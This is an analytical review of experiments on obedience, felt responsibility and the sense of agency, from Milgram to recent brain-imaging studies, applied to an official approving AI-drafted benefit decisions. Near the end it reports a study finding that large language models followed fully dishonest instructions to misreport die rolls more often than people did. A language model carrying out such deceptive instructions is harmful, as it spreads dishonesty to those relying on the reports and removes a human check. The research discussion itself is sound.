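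Madary and Faas and colleagues could both be right. In the Faas study, people with one option felt less responsible even though they also clicked on a simple, predictable screen. But they gave their ratings after a crash, and Madary is talking about how an action feels while a person performs it. The official might feel fully in control when she presses "approve", and still sincerely answer that the system ended the payments if the family's lawyer asks her in the spring. She would then have felt agency without later judging that she had it, the opposite of what happened with Didion and colleagues' ghost, where people judged that they had caused a movement for which they showed no binding.

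### Changing the official's case

The participants in these experiments were online volunteers, programmers and people writing postcards, and the loan officers worked for a lender. None of them was deciding whether a family should keep its benefits or could expect a call from the family's lawyer. How far the results apply to the official depends on how closely her situation resembles theirs, which varies with the details of her office.

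In the basic case, the system shows her one draft that she did not ask for, and she may approve it or send it back. This is close to the one-option condition, so she will probably judge herself less responsible than if she had written the order. It is also close to the engage-only autopilot, but less like obeying an order, because nobody has told her to approve. It is unknown whether her immediate feeling of agency would be weaker, because Faas and colleagues did not measure it, and pressing the button has as predictable a result as writing the order herself.

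*Several drafts.* If the system offered her a choice between ending the payments and posting the income form again, the drone experiment suggests that she would feel about as responsible as someone with many options. The second draft might also make her wonder why the family had not replied, which could lead her to the note about the move. But a system that had missed the note might instead offer to end the payments this month or next month, and neither option would be good. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices, which they think should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. Their experiment does not show whether pseudo-choices would keep people feeling responsible, because every video except the last included a good option.

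If the official read the file, decided to end the payments and asked the system to write the order, she selected the action and the system only wrote it out. The ghost experiment suggests that she would judge herself the cause of the action, and the studies of writing suggest that a detailed request would make the text feel more like hers. If a colleague set up the system months ago to draft an order whenever a form is overdue, she has specified nothing. Baum and colleagues recommend a middle way for AI agents that act too often for anyone to approve each step. The person in charge sets out beforehand what the agent should respect and when it must stop and ask, then revises these instructions after seeing what it did. The official might require the system never to draft an order to end payments within three months of a change of address. She would then help select every action, including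 those she never looked at.

However, writing the prompt herself does not protect the family. If she had missed the note before she asked for the order, the draft would contain her mistake, and she would have less reason to question it than if it had come from somebody else.

The people overseeing the drone had seven seconds, enough to accept a single recommendation and not much else. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent error, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Part of that time must have gone into fixing it, so the figures do not show that more time would have helped those who didn't fix it. More time does allow the official to open the file, which she needs to make a decision of her own. The effect of haste on felt responsibility seems small in comparison, since time pressure lowered it by only two points in Salatino and colleagues'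 experiment with cadets and officers.

The length of the queue matters as well as the time for each draft. Judging by what people told Dissanayake and colleagues, an official who has seen thirty correct drafts will probably pay less attention to the thirty-first. Catching a wrong draft may make her more careful with the next one, but perhaps not for long.

So far, nobody has pressured the official to accept the draft. Suppose her superior now compares how many drafts each member of staff sends back and asks those with high numbers to explain themselves. The button and the draft are the same, but she may have to justify declining, and the system's selection has her superior's authority behind it. The closest experimental comparison is the second commander study, in which having to follow an instruction on a screen lengthened time estimates and made participants feel less responsible. Approving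 the draft now resembles both obeying an order and engaging an autopilot, even though the superior has never given an order about this family.

The official may also be wrong to think that her superior expects her to approve. In the commander study, the experimenter told participants when they were free to ignore an instruction, but offices are seldom that clear. If nobody in her department has sent back a draft for a year, she may conclude that she is not supposed to, while her superior may think the drafts have been excellent.

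## Does a weaker sense of agency make refusal less likely?

A superior who questions his staff about every draft they reject will probably see fewer rejections, but this may be because they are worried rather than because they feel less like the authors of their decisions. The fifth premise is specifically about this sense of authorship. Caspar and colleagues illustrate the premise in their 2021 brain-imaging paper with a worker whose manager orders him to neglect safety rules. They suggest that if the order weakens his sense of agency, he may take risks he would otherwise have avoided.

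Compliance and a weak sense of agency could go together for three reasons. A weak sense of agency could cause compliance, which is the premise. Complying could weaken the sense of agency, because someone who has just done as she was told has little reason to feel that the act was hers. Or something else could cause both. For example, an official with two hundred drafts to review might have no time to read them, and so approve them all and feel uninvolved.

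If a weak sense of agency causes compliance, a screen that made the official feel more like the author of the decision would lead her to send back more bad drafts. If not, the screen would change how she felt, but she would send back no more bad drafts than before, and the family would still lose its payments.

### Milgram's experiments

In the standard version of Milgram's experiment, a volunteer read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and gave him an electric shock for each mistake, adding 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, in up to four increasingly insistent phrases. Of 40 men, 26 (65 per cent) continued to the highest shock, and this is the figure that Caspar and colleagues and most other writers quote.

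Milgram then varied the set-up many times. These versions, each with 40 volunteers, bear most directly on the premise:

| Version | Continued to the highest shock |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room | 26 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 |
| Volunteer has to press the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 9 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 4 |
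| Another "teacher", also an actor, delivers the shocks | 37 |

In the last version, the volunteer did a supporting task while somebody else pressed the switches, and only three of the 40 volunteers refused to go on. This is Milgram's best evidence that a weaker sense of agency makes refusal less likely, because people who contribute less to a harm presumably feel less that they caused it. He thought the same was true of bureaucracies, where most people who take part in a harmful policy never carry it out themselves.

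However, the volunteers also saw the other teacher continue. Another person's example can matter a great deal, since only four people went on to the end when two others refused. Refusing may also have seemed less useful because the other teacher might have carried on anyway. Milgram did not measure how much agency anyone felt, so the result is consistent with the premise but does not show that a weaker sense of agency made the difference.

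In *Level of Destructive Obedience as a Function of Transmitter and Executant Roles*, Kilham and Mann (1974) had some Australian students pass on the experimenter's orders to give shocks and others carry them out. About 54 per cent of those who passed orders on continued to the end, compared with 28 per cent of those who pressed the switches.

The official approving a draft is in some ways more like the students who passed orders on, because she did not make the decision and a machine will carry it out. If the difference between the two roles applied to her, she would be less likely to refuse the drafted order than the dictated one, which she has to type herself. But students who passed on an order were also further from the learner and had less to do when he appeared to suffer. In Milgram's versions, greater distance from the victim was enough to lower refusals, and the official is equally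 far from the family in all three of her cases.

After the session, Milgram asked 118 volunteers to divide the responsibility for the shocks between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed took less of it than those who had refused, about 36 per cent against 48 per cent, as the premise requires. But both groups gave the experimenter almost the same share, about 38 or 39 per cent. The obedient volunteers instead put more of the responsibility on the learner, who had got the answers wrong. This does not fit well with a theory in which responsibility passes upwards to the authority. The volunteers also answered after they had obeyed or refused, so those who had gone to 450 volts had a reason to play down their own part.

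Another problem is that some volunteers may not have believed the story. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, notes that recent work on the volunteers' reports found no strong evidence that they believed it. Other researchers cite the volunteers' shaking hands and nervousness as evidence of belief, but people also show physical signs of stress in a virtual version that they know is fake. Disbelief could cause both obedience and a weaker feeling of responsibility, because someone who suspects that the learner is unharmed has less reason to stop and less to feel responsible for.

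### Responsibility and stopping

If a weak sense of responsibility makes people obey, those who obey should generally accept less responsibility than those who refuse. Mantell and Panzarella (1976), in *Obedience and Responsibility*, tested this in a version of Milgram's experiment with men in West Germany and found that those who obeyed did not always accept less responsibility. Some men gave every shock and accepted all the responsibility, while others refused and accepted none. The researchers concluded that it is wrong to picture people under orders as passively giving up all sense of personal responsibility.

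Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) found a clearer link in *In Their Own Words*. They analysed what participants said during and just after Burger's American repetition of Milgram's experiment, which he had stopped soon after 150 volts to spare people the worst of the distress. Those who expressed a sense of personal responsibility were less likely to have followed the experimenter's instructions.

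Spontaneous comments are less likely than questionnaire answers to reflect an idea that the questions suggested. But some came after the decision, and a person who is about to refuse, or has just done so, is likely to explain herself by saying that she could not be responsible for hurting the man. The remark may then be a way of announcing the refusal rather than a sign of what caused it. Someone who continues has much less reason to mention responsibility.

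Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning responsibility themselves. Tilker (1970), in *Socially Responsible Behavior as a Function of Observer Responsibility and Victim Feedback*, had students watch another person give shocks to a learner, and told some of the students that they were fully responsible for the learner's welfare. These students were more likely to protest or step in, particularly when they could see and hear the learner suffer. Since Tilker decided who was responsible, the students' later behaviour could not have caused the difference in responsibility.

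In *Administrative Obedience* (1986), the experiment that most resembles a benefits office, Meeus and Raaijmakers told participants in Utrecht to make 15 increasingly upsetting remarks to a job applicant during a test that would decide whether he got the job. The applicant, an actor, protested, became distressed and failed. More than 90 per cent of participants made all 15 remarks, but none did so in a control group that could choose when to stop. The harm was psychological and administrative rather than physical, and obedience was well above the 65 per cent Milgram found.

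In a later version, the researchers told participants that they would be legally liable for any harm to the applicant, and obedience fell sharply. This is good evidence that holding people responsible can make them refuse. It is weaker evidence that feeling responsible has this effect, because people who might have to pay damages have a reason to stop regardless of how responsible they feel. Similarly, the official would probably send back more drafts if she had to repay wrongly stopped benefits from her own salary, even if every draft still felt like the system's work.

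These experiments suggest that responsibility matters most when somebody assigns it clearly and in advance. None of them measured whether people felt in control of their actions, and a person can accept full responsibility for a job while feeling little control over it.

### Obeying because one agrees

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject the idea that obedient people hand over their agency. According to their theory of engaged followership, people obey an authority when they identify with it and believe in its goals. In their view, Milgram's volunteers continued because they thought they were helping science, and those who refused identified more with the learner. An obedient person could therefore have a strong sense of agency.

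Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) tested this in *Working Toward the Experimenter* by describing the versions of Milgram's experiment to psychologists and students and asking how far each would lead people to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. More of Milgram's volunteers had obeyed in the versions that the raters expected to encourage identification with the experimenter. Since the raters judged the set-ups and not the volunteers, this shows that the theory can account for the pattern, but not what went on in the volunteers' minds.

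Burger and colleagues also found that the more the experimenter's prompts sounded like orders, the less people followed them. If people obeyed out of submission to authority, a direct order should work better than a reminder that the experiment needs them to continue. However, the prompts came in a fixed sequence with the most order-like one last, so only the most reluctant people heard it.

Caspar gives the main reply in defense of Milgram. She argues that if volunteers obeyed only because they wanted to help science, they should have obeyed at a similar rate in every version, but many more refused when the learner was in the same room or the experimenter was absent. This is a good objection to the claim that enthusiasm for science alone explains the obedience. It is less effective against Haslam and Reicher, who would say that people identify more with a learner sitting beside them and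 less with an experimenter on the telephone.

*Normalizing Trust* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2017) re-examines interviews that Milgram's team held with volunteers straight after the session. Many who had obeyed said they did not think the learner was really being harmed. This explanation is a problem for both theories because it requires neither a loss of agency nor devotion to science, only trust that the experimenter would not let anything terrible happen.

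Caspar's experiments give mixed evidence. In her 2021 study, she gave half the participants a scientific reason for the orders, and they refused 20 per cent of the orders to give a shock. The other half, who heard no reason, refused 43 per cent. Of the 70 people who said they had not deliberately disobeyed, 31 gave helping the research as a reason, 31 gave respect for authority, and 17 said that the shocks did no lasting harm. Yet participants' scores on a questionnaire about identifying with the experimenter did not predict how often they refused, and the Bayes factor of 0.12 is evidence against any link.

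Caspar also cites a comparison of young Rwandans in Rwanda and in Belgium. Those in Rwanda identified more with the experimenter, and those in Belgium refused more often. She takes this as a sign that identification is not critical, but engaged followership predicts this pattern. The comparison is weak evidence for either side because it covers only two groups, which differed in many other ways.

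If the engaged followership account is even partly right, the premise is false for some of the people who most need to refuse. Suppose the official believes her office must stop wrongful payments and the system helps it do so. She might feel a strong sense of agency when she approves the draft, and be proud of doing useful work. Raising her sense of agency would not help the family unless it also led her to open the file.

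### Experiments in which people could refuse

Most experiments on orders and binding could not test whether a weaker sense of agency makes refusal less likely, because almost nobody disobeyed. Caspar reports that of about 800 people she had tested, only 27 disobeyed, 21 of them to spare the other participant. She therefore designed a task to produce more refusals.

The 180 volunteers worked in pairs outside the scanner, but the set-up was otherwise much the same as in the earlier scanner experiment, with recorded orders and two working buttons. Of the 96 orders, 64 were to give the other person a shock. Caspar measured disobedience as the share of shock orders that each agent refused.

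People who said they had felt more responsible refused more often, with a correlation of 0.30, so felt responsibility accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in refusal. Feeling bad about the shocks had a correlation of the same size with refusal. Caspar reported no results for time estimates.

Four of the six versions of the task included a block in which participants could freely choose whether to give shocks. If this choice strengthened their sense of agency in general, they should have refused more orders. But among people who were paid for each shock and had heard a scientific reason for the orders, 8 of 30 said they had deliberately disobeyed when there was a free block, compared with 13 of 30 when there was not. Some explained that they were willing to follow orders in one block because they had been free in the other. The groups were small, and the free block made no such difference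 among people who were paid but had heard no reason (23 and 24 of 30). If the effect is real, though, having some free choice can make people more willing to obey orders. An official who decides the difficult cases herself might similarly feel entitled to approve the rest without reading them.

#### Rwandans born after the genocide

In *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022) used nearly the same task with 144 students of Rwandan descent, all born after the genocide of 1994. Half lived in Rwanda and half in Belgium. This time, they also measured binding, so they could compare refusals with both binding and felt responsibility.

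Felt responsibility again predicted refusal. Time estimates did not, but the test was weak because the researchers had to discard the estimates of 78 of the 144 people, whose guesses did not rise reliably with the real delay. For trials where people obeyed an order to give a shock, the Bayes factor was 0.32, which barely counts as evidence against a link between time estimates and refusal. For trials where they obeyed an order not to give one, it was 0.91, which is inconclusive.

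The difference between the two countries is harder to reconcile with the premise. Participants in Belgium refused 36 per cent of the orders to give a shock and those in Rwanda refused 4 per cent, but the two groups felt about equally responsible. They also gave similar time estimates when they obeyed an order to give a shock. These measures of agency and responsibility therefore do not explain why one group refused more often.

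Other measures predicted refusal better. People refused more often if their brains responded more strongly to the sight of the victim's pain, or if their brain activity suggested that they paid less attention to the order. Those who showed less deference to authority on a questionnaire, or who thought their families had suffered more in the genocide, also refused more often. Any of these factors could affect both refusal and the sense of agency. Someone who feels another person's pain sharply, for example, may be more likely to refuse to inflict it and to feel responsible when she does.

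#### Civilians and officer cadets in a scanner

Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says “No!”*, scanned 56 civilians during a similar task. In pilot sessions, nobody disobeyed, and people said afterwards that they had not dared to in a hospital. The researchers therefore told participants that they were not obliged to follow the instructions and that the decision was theirs. After that, about three-quarters refused at least a tenth of the shock orders, and 14 people refused more than nine-tenths. Being told this increased refusal more than any difference in the sense of agency that these studies detected.

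Tricoche and colleagues predicted that people with stronger binding would refuse more. They tested this with error scores (the estimate minus the real delay) and z-scores, which remove differences in people's average estimates. Neither score correlated significantly with refusal (−0.24 for the error score and 0.08 for the z-score). Estimates were also about as long when people refused as when they obeyed.

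In the study, people who obeyed more orders to give a shock had higher z-scores on the time estimates, which would mean less agency. The correlation was 0.45, but it appeared only after the analysis controlled for other kinds of obedience. Since a person either obeys or refuses an order to give a shock, the measure of obedience is nearly the reverse of the measure of refusal, which had shown no relation to the same scores. The analysis was also exploratory, so the result needs repeating before it can support the premise.

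The brain imaging evidence is at most suggestive. People who refused more often showed more activity in parts of the middle of the frontal lobe when they decided to obey than when they decided to refuse. Tricoche and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to resolve the conflict between the order and their own view, or to preserve their sense of agency. But the same regions are also involved in many other mental processes, including thinking about other people's minds. In addition, people who refused nearly every order had few obeyed trials from which to estimate their brain activity while obeying.

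Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, repeated the experiment with 53 officer cadets, 48 of whom gave usable time estimates. Their results are the best support for the premise from any measure of binding. Cadets with shorter estimates refused more often, with a correlation of −0.43 for z-scores and a Bayes factor of 11. For error scores, the correlation was −0.29, with an inconclusive Bayes factor of 1.7.

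In the same study, cadets' and civilians' time estimates were on average about 46 ms longer when they disobeyed than when they obeyed, and the z-scores showed that this difference was mainly among the cadets. If longer estimates mean less agency, cadets who felt more agency refused more often, but individual cadets felt less agency when they refused than when they obeyed. The Bayes factors for the difference between obeyed and disobeyed trials were inconclusive, so it may not be real. If it is, one explanation is that refusing an order is unsettling and draws attention away from the tone. The time estimates would then partly measure how distracted people were.

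Felt responsibility predicted the cadets' refusals about as well as it had in Caspar's volunteers, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.31 in the two halves of the session. Feeling bad and feeling sorry for the victim predicted them better, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.65. The table summarises how the agency measures performed:

| Experiment | People | Did felt responsibility predict refusal? | Did time estimates predict refusal? |
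|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar, 2021 | 179 volunteers | Yes, weakly | Not reported |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2022 | 144 Rwandans | Yes, weakly | No, but more than half the data were unusable |
| Tricoche and colleagues, 2024 | 56 civilians | Much as in the cadets, according to the 2025 comparison | No |
| Tricoche and colleagues, 2025 | 53 cadets | Yes, weakly | Yes, but people gave longer estimates when they disobeyed |

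Felt responsibility is thus the more reliable predictor of refusal. But people rated it at the end, once they knew how often they had refused. Someone who had overruled the experimenter forty times had made forty decisions of her own, so she had more reason to say she felt responsible than someone who had always obeyed. The correlation would look the same if refusing had made people feel responsible.

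### Telling the three explanations apart

An experiment can separate the explanations only if it controls when people's sense of agency changes and what else changes with it. The designs used so far differ in how far they manage this:

| Design | Could compliance have lowered the sense of agency? | Could something else have caused both? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare refusals with ratings that people give afterwards | Yes | Yes |
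| Measure agency before each chance to refuse | Less likely, but earlier compliance may still have an effect | Yes |
| Assign people at random to more or less responsibility and count refusals | No | Yes, if the assignment also changes fear, distance or effort |
| Change only the feeling of agency at random and count refusals | No | No |

Most of the evidence comes from comparing refusals with ratings that people gave afterwards. Experiments that compare free choice with orders, such as those of 2016, assign conditions at random or give everyone both, but they vary whether people receive orders and measure the sense of agency. They therefore test whether orders weaken the sense of agency, not whether a weaker sense of agency leads people to obey. In the study by Akyüz and colleagues, participants could not have disobeyed.

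In that study, the group that began with the orders later felt less autonomous, yet took money less than half as often as the others. If a weaker sense of agency made people readier to do harm, this group should have taken more. Beginning with orders may have had other effects, such as reminding people of the rules, and taking money freely is not the same as obeying an order to take it. Still, this is one of the few cases in which random assignment lowered people's autonomy ratings and left them free to act.

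In the 2024 study, Tricoche and colleagues looked at trials on which people obeyed an order to give a shock. Brain activity after the shock did not differ significantly between trials that came just before a refusal and those that came just before another obeyed order. Comparing time estimates in the same way would test more directly whether a weak sense of agency makes people comply. If it does, a person should be less likely to refuse straight after a trial on which her estimate was unusually long. One estimate is a very noisy measure, so the test would need many trials from many people.

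According to both the Rwandan study and the 2024 scanner study, one team used a weak electric current to reduce activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, while people took part in a virtual version of Milgram's experiment. Participants were then quicker to harm an avatar when ordered to. Caspar and colleagues mention this as evidence about the sense of agency, whereas Tricoche and colleagues take the region to be involved in understanding what other people think and feel. If the region is involved in both, we can't tell from this experiment which function had been slowing people down. The researchers also measured how fast people obeyed, not whether they refused.

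A common cause is also hard to rule out over longer periods. If Caspar and colleagues are right about the soldiers they compared in 2020, following orders can weaken the sense of agency over months or years. But they would have to follow the same recruits from their first week to rule out that the army keeps people who are already comfortable with orders.

A decisive experiment would strengthen or weaken people's feeling of agency without changing their options, information or liability, and then count how often they refuse. Nobody seems to have done this. The flash that could test the explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem could also be used here. Researchers could have people approve or reject a series of drafts, some of them wrong, with or without a flash at each key press, and see whether the flash led to more rejections.

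### Obedience to machines

Experiments with robots show that people will take orders from a machine, though perhaps not as readily as from a person. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked people to rename computer files by hand, a tedious job that kept getting longer. When they wanted to stop, either a man or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. With the robot, 46 per cent kept going until the end, compared with 86 per cent with the man.

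The robot kept nearly half its participants at a boring, pointless task, far fewer than the man did. The experiment did not measure the sense of agency, and only the participants themselves suffered from obeying, which is different from harming someone else on a robot's orders. Many participants may also have thought that the researchers behind the robot wanted them to go on, just as the official may think her superior is behind the draft.

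*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested advice instead of orders. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with either a humanoid robot or a human as their assistant. They then faced a war dilemma between soldiers' and civilians' lives, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After their first answer, the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and later recommended protecting them.

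After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human changed their answers, nearly the same proportion. Of these 30, 28 changed their answers again after the opposite advice, and about half of the 30 ended up with their original answer. So a machine's recommendation can influence people as much as a person's, and a contrary recommendation can change their answers back. But every cadet received advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. The researchers did not measure the sense of agency, and many cadets explained their choices by their own values or by the number of lives at stake, so they may have felt that they had reconsidered the question themselves.

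In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report die rolls. Participants earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. Honesty was still fairly common when they had to give the machine explicit rules, but fell to between 12 and 16 per cent when they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

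These experiments are strong evidence that the way people hand over a task affects how they behave. Participants who set a vague goal could profit from lies without having to tell or even describe them. A weaker sense of authorship is a natural explanation, but the experiments measured honesty, not agency. Participants may have felt fully in control of the machine and found it easier to deceive themselves or others about what they had asked for. They also didn't have to refuse anything, so they resemble the manager who tells the drafting system to reduce spending more than the official who receives its drafts.

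The researchers also compared how people and large language models responded to instructions to cheat. The models generally followed fully dishonest instructions more often than people did. This could affect refusals in an office even if nobody's sense of agency changed. When the superior dictates an order, the official who types it might notice the address and object. If he has a system write and send it instead, the office loses that chance of a refusal, however strongly he feels that the decision is his.
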